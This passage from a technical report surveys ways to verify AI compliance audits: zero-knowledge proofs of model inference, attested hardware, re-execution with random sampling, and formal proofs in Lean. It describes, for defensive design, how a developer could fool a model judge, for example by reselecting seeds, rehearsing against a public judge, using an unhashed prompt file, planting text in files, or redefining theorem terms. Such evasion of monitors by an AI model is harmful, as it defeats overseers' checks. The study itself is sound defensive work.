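They also have to agree on more than the original weights. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) rounded nine models in different ways and found that rounding the intermediate results did much more harm than rounding the weights. In several large models, much of the damage came from one table, which supplied the inverse square root for a step that keeps the numbers at a steady size. Making only that table finer brought performance almost back to normal. Two provers could use identical weights and still have judges of very different quality, so the agreed hash should also cover the rounding step sizes and tables.

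Proving the original arithmetic exactly would avoid this problem, but Yoon and colleagues estimate that it could take more than 1,200 times as long. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the company runs its ordinary model and then proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct within a small tolerance. Song objects to rounded models because companies do not serve them, so a proof about one shows little about what customers receive.

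That objection matters little for a model judge, because the parties can agree to use the rounded model. Spot checks, however, are poorly suited to verdicts. Under Song's default settings, a response can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the rule for choosing them. A long essay may still be useful with a few altered words, but a verdict can be a single token, and changing it reverses the result.

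### From GPT-2 to models that could audit code

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. GPT-2 is an old model with about 0.1 billion parameters, far too weak to audit anything. Jolt Atlas takes about 38 seconds to prove a run of a model the same size, but does so on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete replies instead of single tokens. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a small Google model, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. The Gemma model appears to be the version with 0.27 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues measured 57 tokens a minute for a model of that size on 24 processor threads.

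Much faster systems followed in the second half of 2026. Attestable, a company founded by three mathematicians, launched in August. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that the company hopes governments will use its proofs to show one another that they run AI systems under agreed security rules. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve as open source, and Solberg published Sable. The figures for Attestable come from its own technical post, as relayed in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

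| | Attestable | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |
| Length of text tested | About 16,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second | 53 | About 111 | 41 |
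| Size of a proof | 4 to 8 MB | About 19 MB | 135 MB or more for the full model |
| Zero-knowledge | Yes, according to the company | Yes | No |

The speeds are not directly comparable because the models and text lengths differ, and the evidence for them also varies. Attestable calls its figures "alpha results" and has not named its proof system, and in August outsiders could not rerun its tests. Anyone can run FlashProve and Sable. Computer-checked proofs cover the security of FlashProve's protocol, but not the programs that implement it.

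Sable would need a zero-knowledge layer, which Solberg plans to add, before a developer could use it in an audit. Its proofs currently reveal some of the numbers computed while the model runs, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a model's secret weights. An open judge's weights are already public, but the developer's files go through the same calculation, so the proofs could reveal information about those files.

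FlashProve and Sable rest on hash functions. Jolt Atlas and zkGPT use elliptic curves, so the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 may affect them.

Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Song gives nearly the same range and specifies that it is relative to the time ordinary software takes to read the text. Solberg's overhead is 41 to 50 times, relative to running the same rounded model.

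### Proving a million tokens

A large laboratory's training code could easily fill a million tokens. At DeepProve's single-machine rate of 86 tokens a minute, a proof would take about eight days, and the judge would have perhaps a hundredth as many parameters as the models that Attestable and Solberg used. Attestable's rate of 53 tokens a second would cut that time to a little over five hours, but the judge would have to read the code in about 60 pieces because the system accepts only about 16,000 tokens at a time.

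Reading in pieces could make violations of promise B much harder to detect. The script that assembles a transcript may be in one piece and the reward function that scores it in another, so a judge would have to connect the two to see the violation.

Solberg's timings allow a rough estimate for a judge that reads everything at once. Sable proves four texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but one text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. The number of tokens is the same, so the difference must come mainly from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all the earlier ones. Attention takes time in proportion to the square of the text's length. If it accounts for A seconds of the long text, each short text needs A/16 and all four need A/4, so

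A − A/4 = 398 − 253 = 145

which gives A = 193 seconds, about half of the total. The remaining 205 seconds grow only in proportion to the length. A million tokens is 61 times as long as the tested text, so the proof would take about

61 × 205 + 61² × 193 ≈ 731,000 seconds

The proof would take about eight and a half days on one chip. At the price Solberg uses, that chip time would cost around $500. Nobody has produced a proof for a text this long, and the chip may run out of memory before finishing. For 39,000 tokens, the typical codebase in the SciCoQA test, the same formula gives 26 minutes and about a dollar.

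A judge can also read less by searching for relevant files, as the one in Rowstron's prototype does. The proof then has to cover the searches too, or the developer could leave an incriminating file out of the results. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attaches a proof of each tool's output to the proof of the model's run. Proving a real coding-assistant session took 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. In an audit, the same method could show that a search program ran over every committed file and returned every match.

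### Why the judge's own words need proof

Generating text is normally slower than reading it because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Most of this difference disappears in a proof because the prover starts with the finished transcript. The scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so one pass over the transcript reproduces all the scores. With this method, zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2 on a 512-token transcript, and its prover is 767 times as fast as zkGPT's.

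For each token the judge writes, the prover must also show that the software chose it correctly from the scores for the whole vocabulary. The prover does not have to show why each token is there in text that the judge only reads.

If the judge reasons for several pages before giving its verdict, the proof must cover those pages too. Otherwise, the developer could write them itself, end them with "I found no violation", and then truthfully prove that the model's most likely next word is "compliant". Checking only the verdict takes less work and is enough for a judge that answers immediately. FlashProve's default setting does something similar, since it proves only the single token that follows a text.

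The proof therefore has to cover every token the judge wrote. Sable's proof does this and also covers the rule for when the model stops, so the developer cannot cut the reasoning short just before the judge finds a problem. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply, but its test is looser than requiring the most likely token each time, and a shortened reply still passes.

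### The order of steps

A valid proof shows that some combination of files and seed led to "compliant". It does not show how many combinations the developer tried. If the developer may choose the seed, a cheat succeeds whenever

M(p, D, s) = compliant for at least one pair of D and s

Suppose a doctored set of files passes with only one seed in 50. The developer can run the public judge with different seeds until one passes, which takes about 50 tries, and then prove that run.

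If the parties draw the seed after the developer has committed to its files, the developer has to choose D without knowing s. Its best chance of success is then

max over D of Pr over s [M(p, D, s) = compliant]

For the files in the example, this is 2%. To get the seed, the parties can each commit to a random number and then add the two numbers, as in a repeatable audit. They can use the same sum to pick the prompt from a list of questions that both accept as equivalent.

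The developer has to reveal its number first because whoever goes second learns the seed early and can still back out. If the developer went second, it could run the judge privately and withdraw on some pretext when the verdict was bad. The verifier gains nothing from going second because it can't run the judge without the files. The agreement also needs a deadline, and a missing proof has to count as a failed audit. Otherwise, the developer could respond to a bad verdict by blaming a broken chip and drawing a new seed, as many times as it liked.

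A developer can still test its files before it commits to them. Because the judge is public, the developer can try a thousand versions with many seeds and prompts, then commit to the one that passes most often. If that version passes 60% of the time, the late draw limits the developer's chance to 60%. The verifier can lower this chance by requiring the files to pass several independent draws. With five draws, a cheating developer's chance falls to 0.6^5, or about 8%, while an honest developer whose files pass 99% of the time would pass all five 95% of the time. But some files may fool the judge with every seed and prompt, and more draws would not catch them.

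Timing can help a little. If the developer must commit to its code every day during training, it has less time to rehearse and must rehearse with code that its engineers actually use. The parties could also run the audit with a model released after the commitment. The developer could not have practised on that model, although it could have practised on a similar one.

### A judge that the developer cannot run

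Keeping the judge's weights secret would prevent direct rehearsal. But only the verifier would have the weights and only the developer would have the files, so neither could run the judge alone. The proofs described so far do not solve this problem, because they require the prover to have everything needed for the calculation.

One solution is secure multi-party computation, in which each party splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares. To share the number 12, a party could keep 1,012 and send −1,000. The parties calculate with the shares and combine them only at the end to get the verdict. Another solution is homomorphic encryption, which lets one party calculate with the other's encrypted data without decrypting it. Attested hardware could also hold both secrets.

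Such private computation still needs a check that the other side ran the right model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes protocols that add this check. In one, the user hides marker tokens at random positions in the prompt to test whether the agreed model ran. Another, built on a multi-party system called SIGMA, was about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge method for one pass through Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

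*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a method that is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and also runs on a model with 70 billion parameters. It splits the work between two servers and keeps the text private as long as the servers do not collude. However, it works only for open-weight models, so a developer could still rehearse on its own copy of the model.

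A secret judge also has to be fair, and a proof of inference can provide some evidence that it is. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how the owner of a secret model can prove the model's score on a public test. The verifier could commit to its judge and prove how the judge performed on a few hundred invented cases, including harmless code that resembles a violation. The commitment would then tie the verifier to the same judge in the real audit. The developer would learn how often the judge makes mistakes on such cases, but could not rule out a hidden trigger that none of them contained.

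## Attested hardware and re-execution as cheaper evidence

Proving a run of a model judge takes tens of times as much computing as the run itself, and more for long texts. Two other kinds of evidence take less computing and can also show that the agreed model produced a verdict. A sealed processor can sign a statement of what it ran, or someone can run the same work again and compare the results. Neither limits the chance of success for every possible cheat, as a proof's soundness error does. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer if it uses a sealed processor, and relies on guards, random sampling and its own computers if the work is run again.

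### A processor that signs for the verdict

Basic attestation covers only the program that a machine loaded. Duddu and He extend it to the model, its input and its output. In an audit, their method would work like this:

1. The agreed program starts in a sealed region of the developer's machine, and the verifier checks the attestation of its code.
2. The program hashes the judge's weights. This took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the program has to do it only once, at startup.
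3. The program hashes the developer's files after copying them into sealed memory, so nobody can swap them between the hashing and the reading.
4. The judge reads the files and gives a verdict, and the program signs everything together:

σ = Sign(Hash(prompt, σ_files, σ_model, verdict), nonce)

Here σ_files and σ_model are the signed hashes of the files and the weights. The verifier compares the file hash with the developer's published commitment. If they match, and the hardware can be trusted, this establishes the same claim as a proof of inference. In Duddu and He's tests on reading-comprehension questions, hashing and signing added only 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time.

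Sealed hardware can also protect both sides' secrets. In *Attestable Audits*, the sealed program creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. A company encrypts its model with that key before sending it, an auditor does the same with its test questions, and only the sealed program can decrypt either. A verifier could supply a secret judge the same way, so the developer could not practice against it beforehand.

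The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's servers. It answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Amazon's sealed regions could not use AI chips, so the model ran on an ordinary processor with its weights rounded to four bits.

| | Four processor cores, sealed | Four processor cores, not sealed | Nvidia L40S chip, not sealed |
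|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Sealing the processor reduced its speed by only 10%, but more than doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from running without an AI chip. At 1.84 tokens per second, processing a million tokens of training code would take more than six days.

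Newer AI chips can themselves run in a sealed mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with this mode on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips. Well-configured systems generally lost 1 to 3%, while systems using some standard software settings lost 30 to 40%. One reason is that each command to a sealed chip takes about 12 microseconds longer, and good software avoids most of this delay by sending many commands as one. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and they measured only speed, not security. Still, their figures suggest that a large AI judge could run in sealed hardware at almost its normal speed.

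*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a protocol in which a jointly signed plan limits what the verifier may ask the sealed judge. Its open-source code runs the whole process on rented sealed hardware. In the paper's example, ordinary code also searches each answer for personal data before the answer leaves that hardware. The paper describes the system as a basic prototype and gives no error rates for its judgments.

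### What the signature covers

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's sealed hardware, warns that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If the judge misses a violation, the hardware will still sign the wrong verdict.

The signed hash may also leave out something important. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this perhaps the most likely failure. Suppose the program reads the judge's prompt from a settings file that the hash does not cover. The developer could then tell the judge to approve everything, and the signature would still be valid. Duddu and He avoid this mistake by signing the prompt too.

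Another gap is that a program can change after it loads. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) adds a small monitor that allows only the agreed operation to write to the output while the program runs, and records any violation in a set of flags. The verifier accepts the signed report only if every flag shows that the run followed the rules. *KNOX* (2026) signs every step of an AI agent's run, including each call to the model. A judge that searches through hundreds of files would need something similar.

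Even a perfect record of one sealed program reveals nothing about other programs on the same machine. A developer could run the approved reward function in one sealed region and a forbidden one in another. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

The hidden work would reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days and 10^25, the limit in promise A, in a little over three years. If the developer hid 10% of its capacity, the work would reach that limit in about 116 days. The verifier therefore needs other evidence of how the developer uses its remaining chips.

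### Why a rival may reject the chip

Researchers keep finding ways to break into sealed hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with access to the machine places a device between the processor and its memory. Both work because these processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so an observer can recognise repeats. A full fix requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that used only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Anyone with a chip's signing secrets can produce convincing reports about programs that never ran.

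Other attacks use side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing or power use. Duddu and He block one by padding every answer to the same length, so response time reveals nothing, but their analysis excludes attacks through the hardware's own side channels. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses similar hardware to attest properties of large models, excludes physical attacks.

Those exclusions make sense for an ordinary cloud customer. AMD's design assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically, and *TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. In a compliance audit, however, the machine's guard may be the party under suspicion. A developer that houses the machine can take it apart, and a stolen key would let it forge a verdict of "compliant", while a verifier that houses it could use similar attacks to read the developer's files. A site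 guarded by both would be safer for both.

Guards cannot protect against the chip manufacturer. Anyone who controls the keys it uses to certify its chips could certify a fake one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so China would have to believe that no American agency could obtain those keys or alter the chips. Gloria Z considers this the hardest problem to solve.

Using hardware from several manufacturers helps prevent forged attestations, but it doesn't help keep the developer's files secret. *Attestable Audits* points out that the parties could repeat an audit on different kinds of hardware and decide later which attestations to trust. If the verifier requires all the attestations to agree, a forger has to break every kind of hardware. But each machine also holds the developer's files, so a spy has to break only one to read them.

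Cankaya argues that rival states should put little effort into building a chip that both can trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The wiring stays the same, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Gloria Z is more hopeful, because demand for private AI services gives companies a reason to fix many of the flaws. Projects such as OpenTitan also publish complete designs for security chips, but this does not show that the factory followed them.

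These objections are much weaker when both parties are companies in the same country. Both may already keep secrets on rented sealed hardware, and a court can punish a company that tampers with it.

### Running the work again

Cankaya's design, a working draft from 2026, does without a shared chip. Each side trusts its own computers, and both have to trust only simple optical parts that they can inspect. The system first records what the developer's servers do:

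1. Network taps hash the data that enters and leaves a group of servers. They are fixed circuits with no software, which leaves little for an attacker to exploit.
2. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the hashes to both sides. The developer recomputes them to confirm that the taps send nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists which job each group of hashes belongs to.

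The checking can happen much later:

4. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The developer enters the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre, along with the model and its settings. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.
6. Each set of computers checks the data against the hashes, runs the job again and compares the output with the recorded one. It then looks for violations, using a model judge if the rule needs one.
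7. If the computers agree, a short signed result leaves the room. Usually it lists only the hashes they checked. Equipment at the exit removes hidden signals, such as timing.

For the outputs to match exactly, the developer also has to record details such as the type of chip and the batch size.

Running a large model requires fast AI chips, which both sides may distrust. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give such a chip the job's input but withhold the output the developer claimed. Even a compromised chip cannot copy an output it has not received, so it has to do the calculation. The small computer then compares the chip's output with the developer's.

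A model judge can fit into this system in two ways. The developer can run it on ordinary servers, where the taps record its work, and the isolated room can re-run a sample of its verdicts. Or the judge can run only in the room, on data the verifier picked. The second arrangement makes it harder for the developer to supply false evidence, because the files have to match what crossed the network during real work. In an ordinary audit, the developer could commit to a clean set of files that it never uses.

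Promise B is harder to check this way because it concerns training. When a finished model answers questions, the important text crosses only a few links, which taps can cover. A training run exchanges far more data between servers, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample much faster links.

Nobody has built the complete system, and it depends on people to watch the doors, inspect the equipment and check for hidden radio signals. A state could build a replica and practise its attack in secret, though the attack would have to defeat every layer of protection at once. Cankaya mainly hopes that a state inside an agreement wants to hide its cheating, so a single detection could be enough to deter it. But a faulty chip could also cause a failed match, so the parties need an agreed way to distinguish faults from cheating.

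### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share p of all recorded jobs break the rule, and a check recognises every violation it sees. The chance that n random checks all come back clean is

(1 − p)^n

The verifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. At the limit,

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

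After 300 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of the jobs. The same 300 checks give this confidence for a million jobs or a billion, because the formula does not include the total number of jobs.

But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so 1% is still 170 million requests. Like spot checks of training steps, the method therefore suits rules that a cheat has to break many times.

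A model judge will not recognise every violation. If it catches a share d of them, a random check finds a violation with probability dp, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(dn)

If d is 0.7, then 300 clean checks show only that the violation rate is below about 1.4%. The verifier would need 429 clean checks to bring that limit back to 1%.

| Clean checks | Limit if the judge catches every violation | Limit if it catches 70% | Limit if it catches 10% |
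|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.43% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.043% | 0.30% |

The detection rate d is hard to know, because a cheat will choose violations that the judge tends to miss. A judge that caught 70% of violations in testing might catch 10% of these, or none. If it catches none, even a million clean checks put no upper bound on the number of violations.

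The formula also assumes that every check comes back clean, which false alarms make unlikely. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of compliant jobs, an honest developer has a 5% chance of 300 clean results (0.99^300). On most days, somebody would have to resolve a few flags on appeal before the verifier could use the formula. If three flags remain unresolved, the verifier has to allow that all three could be real violations. The 3 in the formula then rises to about 7.8, so 300 checks give a limit of 2.6% even if the judge misses no violations.

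Random sampling also makes full proofs more practical. Cankaya would replace the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs if they mature, because the verifier's computers would then never touch the developer's data. The older system zkLLM takes 803 seconds per proof, so one chip can make about 108 proofs a day. A hundred chips, 0.05% of the fleet in the example, could make about 11,000. If all passed, they would limit false reports to below 0.028% of requests. Newer systems are much faster. Attestable reports a speed of 53 tokens per second, at which a text as long as zkLLM's would take 39 seconds.

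The main obstacle is again rounding, because Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce the chips' exact arithmetic inside a proof. If the rule needs a model judge, the verifier must still divide the limit by d.

### Lighter cryptographic checks

Some newer methods check only part of a model's calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover runs the model and commits to all its intermediate results with a tree of hashes, which lets the prover reveal one result and show that it belongs to the commitment. The verifier picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the prover reveals only the values along them. A different model would produce different values almost everywhere, so checking a few paths can expose a substituted model.

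This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the proofs are somewhat larger and soundness is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues tried several natural ways to fake the intermediate results of Llama-2-7B and an image classifier. All of these failed, but a cleverer method might succeed. The researchers recommend the approach for large services, where repeated checks make detection likely. If each check had a 10% chance of exposing a cheat, 44 checks would expose it with 99% probability. A single yearly audit provides fewer chances to detect cheating.

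Revealing the values also risks exposing secrets, because the model computes them from the developer's files. The parties would have to compare the values in an isolated room or hide them with further cryptography.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) turns the intermediate results into a polynomial and has the prover open it at points the verifier chooses. The verifier does not have to run the model, but the method relies on pairings, an operation on elliptic curves, so the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 may affect it.

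The hidden marker tokens in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* are very good at detecting a different model. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale, while one extra training step changed the scores by at least 471. But with 128 ordinary tokens and three markers, the computer running the model could skip one token at random and escape detection 98% of the time.

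A stronger version adds a secret signal to every token, and the user looks for it in the output. A cheat has at most a 1% chance of guessing the signal. The user's software misreads it about 1% of the time, and the protocol requires a correct reading at every position. If these misreadings were independent, an honest run on 128 tokens would pass only 28% of the time (0.99^128), so the user would have to tolerate some errors.

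Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for cases where two servers report different results for the same calculation. A referee compares the servers' records at the halfway point to learn which half contains the first difference, then keeps halving until it reaches a single step. For a calculation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds, and the referee has to carry out only that one step itself. It can identify the correct result as long as one server is honest. The same method could help in Cankaya's isolated room when the two sides' computers produce different results, because a very simple device could act as the referee. It would show which computer made the error, but not whether the error was deliberate.

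## Models that write formal claims for a checker to verify

Proofs of inference and attested hardware can show that the agreed model judge ran, but its verdict may still be wrong. A model can instead write something that a small, trusted program or the parties themselves can check. How much this helps depends on what the model writes:

| The model writes | Example for promise B, the ban on training a model against its own reasoning | What catches a mistake |
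|---|---|---|
| A checking program | A program that replaces the reasoning in sampled episodes and compares the scores | People who read and test the program |
| A formal specification | An equation under which changing the reasoning never changes the score | People who compare the equation with the promise |
| A formal proof | A proof that one particular reward function satisfies the equation | A proof checker |

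A mistake in a formal proof does little harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again. But a faulty checking program can miss a violation, and a faulty specification can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim.

### Checking programs

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted model could write the circuit for any calculation that cryptography can handle. For promise A, the cap of 10^25 operations per training run, the model would write the circuit that adds up the log. The developer would then prove that its log passes, and the model's skill at arithmetic would no longer matter.

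The model should write the program from the rule alone, before it sees any confidential files. A program is much longer than a one-word verdict, so a model that had read the files could leak secrets through the program. Text planted in the files could also trick the model into writing a program that approves them. If the model has only the public rule, both sides can read the program, test it on invented files and have their own models look for faults.

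Such faults can be serious. Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it knew a quantum circuit that could attack elliptic curves using stated resources, without revealing the circuit. The proof covered a run of a simulator that measured the resources the secret circuit used. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a proof of a better result. The cryptography worked correctly, but the simulator was faulty, and the company found an input that made it misreport the resources used.

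*Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) describes formal proofs that a circuit matches a higher-level description of the same condition, which are a stronger safeguard than testing. A model could write both the circuit and the proof, so people would have to read only the description.

### Proofs that a small program can check

The proof checker Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a program of that type. To check a proof, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the program has the right type. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a finished proof to a cryptographic certificate. The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether a person, a search program or an AI produced it.

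The kernel might have a bug, so the parties could require several independent kernels to accept each proof. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can check Lean's whole mathematical library and takes 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro also proved parts of it correct. Requiring several model judges to agree would fail honest developers more often, but requiring several kernels should not, because a correct proof should pass every correct kernel.

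A dishonest proof can also exploit the way the parties use the kernel. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents submit proofs to fixed checkers, with rules that block two obvious tricks. The first is to redefine the terms of the theorem so that it becomes easy to prove. A developer could use this trick on promise B by defining "reasoning" as text that is always empty, so that changing it is impossible and the promise follows in one line. To prevent this, the submitted file may import only the official statement, and a separate file that the agent does not control compares the proof with that statement. The second trick is to add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, so Lean must report that the proof uses no axioms.

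### Promise B as a theorem

With R(p, c, a) again standing for the score of a prompt, reasoning and answer, the strictest version of promise B is the theorem

∀ p, c, c′, a: R(p, c, a) = R(p, c′, a)

where ∀ means "for all". Suppose the reward function receives a transcript in which a vertical bar separates the reasoning from the answer, and it scores everything after the first bar. In "plan|12", it scores "12". This looks compliant, but a model that tried to prove the theorem would fail, because the reasoning may itself contain a bar. If the reasoning is "plan|cheat", the transcript is "plan|cheat|12" and the function scores "cheat|12", which includes part of the reasoning.

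The developer could fix the function by making it score only the text after the last bar. That text never depends on the reasoning, even if the answer contains a bar, so the theorem would then be true and have a short proof.

Alternatively, the developer could leave the function unchanged and add an assumption to the theorem that the reasoning never contains a bar. This version can also be proved, but it does not cover a model that learns to write bars in its reasoning. Somebody has to decide whether the assumption is acceptable given the rest of the training system, so the parties should agree on the theorem, including its assumptions, before the developer starts the proof.

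A model can also write the reward function and its proof together. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls this "vericoding". A person writes the specification, and an AI writes the code and a proof that the code meets it. In November 2025, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Current models probably do better. Even at 27%, a developer could keep trying until the checker accepted a proof, because failed attempts do not weaken the accepted proof.

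### Hiding the code and the proof

A theorem about a secret reward function contains the function, so the developer cannot simply publish the theorem and its proof. As with a taint-analysis certificate, it can instead show in zero knowledge that it knows a program s and a formal proof π with

Hash(s) = h and Kernel(Complies(s), π) = accept

Here h is the published hash and Complies is the formal rule. The kernel can check far more kinds of argument than taint analysis can.

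Existing systems for Lean solve a slightly easier problem, in which the theorem is public and only its proof is secret. One is zkPi, which covers only part of Lean's language. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, built two more. Their microLean is a simplified language with its own small checker. Their macroLean runs an existing Lean checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove a run of any ordinary program, so it covers all of Lean. They tested both on three very easy theorems:

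| Theorem | Time for Lean to check the proof | Time to make a microLean proof | Time to make a macroLean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| If "not not not A", then "not A" | 1.2 milliseconds | 3.4 seconds | 15 minutes |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 milliseconds | 17 seconds | 19 minutes |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 milliseconds | 67 seconds | 16 minutes |

The microLean system could not handle a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Most of macroLean's time goes into a final step that adds zero knowledge and shrinks the result to about four kilobytes. The circuit for this step has a fixed size, so a harder theorem would not make the step slower.

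The rest of macroLean's work grows with the theorem. It took 120 seconds for n + m = m + n, about 46,000 times as long as Lean needed. At that ratio, a formal proof that Lean checks in one minute would take about a month. This may be acceptable for a small, isolated reward function, but not for a whole training system.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* tackles the harder problem of hiding the system itself. The developer commits to the secret system and publishes a certificate that the system follows a public rule. One of the examples is a network program that must not wait forever for a reply. It sends a request, counts down a delay, and tries again a limited number of times. A suitable certificate gives each state a rank, such as

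rank = 256 × (attempts left) + (delay left)

where every delay is at most 255. Each tick of the countdown lowers the rank by 1. A new attempt lowers it by 256 and adds at most 255 for the new delay, so the rank still falls. A whole number cannot fall forever without dropping below zero, so the waiting must end. The developer proves in zero knowledge that every step of the secret program obeys the certificate.

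The more general of the paper's two methods handled systems with up to about 4,000 states within two hours. The other works only for programs built from simple linear conditions. It handled about two million states in under half an hour, but ran out of memory on a scheduler for five processes, which required 38,427 separate conditions. Training code is far too complex for either method, although a small controller that decides which text reaches the reward function might be feasible.

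The public certificate can also leak information. The formula above reveals an upper limit on the program's delays, and in an extreme case a certificate could reveal the whole system. The paper leaves the choice of a safe certificate to the user. Both methods also rely on elliptic curves, so the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 may affect them.

### A dated record of each proof

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system supplies a machine-checkable proof with each answer. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a predicate φ that a computer can always decide. An output y complies for the signed inputs x exactly when

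φ(x, y) = 1

In a tax case, x might be signed income documents and y the tax due. The procedure has four steps:

1. The AI produces the output and the proof, and an independent program checks the proof.
2. Before anyone acts on the output, its user commits to the question, the specification, the output, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time. The commitment goes into a ledger that allows additions but no changes.
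3. The user acts on the output.
4. If an audit follows, the user reveals the proof.

The timestamp stops a company from acting first and looking for a justification later. Before each training run, a developer could use the same procedure to commit to its reward function and a proof that the function satisfies promise B.

Avni and colleagues built three examples, covering tax calculations, the compliance of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. They used Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and a logic for rules about measurements that change over time. Such a rule might require a car to stay at least ten metres behind the next one for five seconds.

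Their predicates can cover every item in a finite list, such as a million recorded training episodes. But the theorem for promise B covers every possible piece of reasoning, so the predicate could instead be "the kernel accepts this proof about this reward function", which a computer can check quickly.

The framework does not cover free prose, whether the inputs are authentic, or whether the specification is correct. All three matter for promise B because deciding whether a passage counts as reasoning requires interpreting prose, the developer may have committed to one reward function and trained with another, and the theorem may not capture what the negotiators meant.

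Rival developers would also object that the auditor eventually reads the proof. The parties could replace that step with a zero-knowledge proof about the committed material, but this would require extra computation, as macroLean illustrates.

### Whether the formal rule matches the promise

The best evidence on translation into formal language comes from mathematics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that language-model agents wrote all the Lean code for a research-level theorem about proofs that involve quantum entanglement. Lean checked every step, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the original paper. So the team and one of that paper's authors traced every definition in the statement down to Lean's basic notions, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

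Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar division of labour. Claude wrote the proofs and laid out each Lean statement beside its English version, and people compared the two. The exercise also exposed an error in the English, where the company had claimed perfect zero knowledge for one of its protocols. The protocol had only a slightly weaker form, in which a simulated transcript may differ very slightly from a real one.

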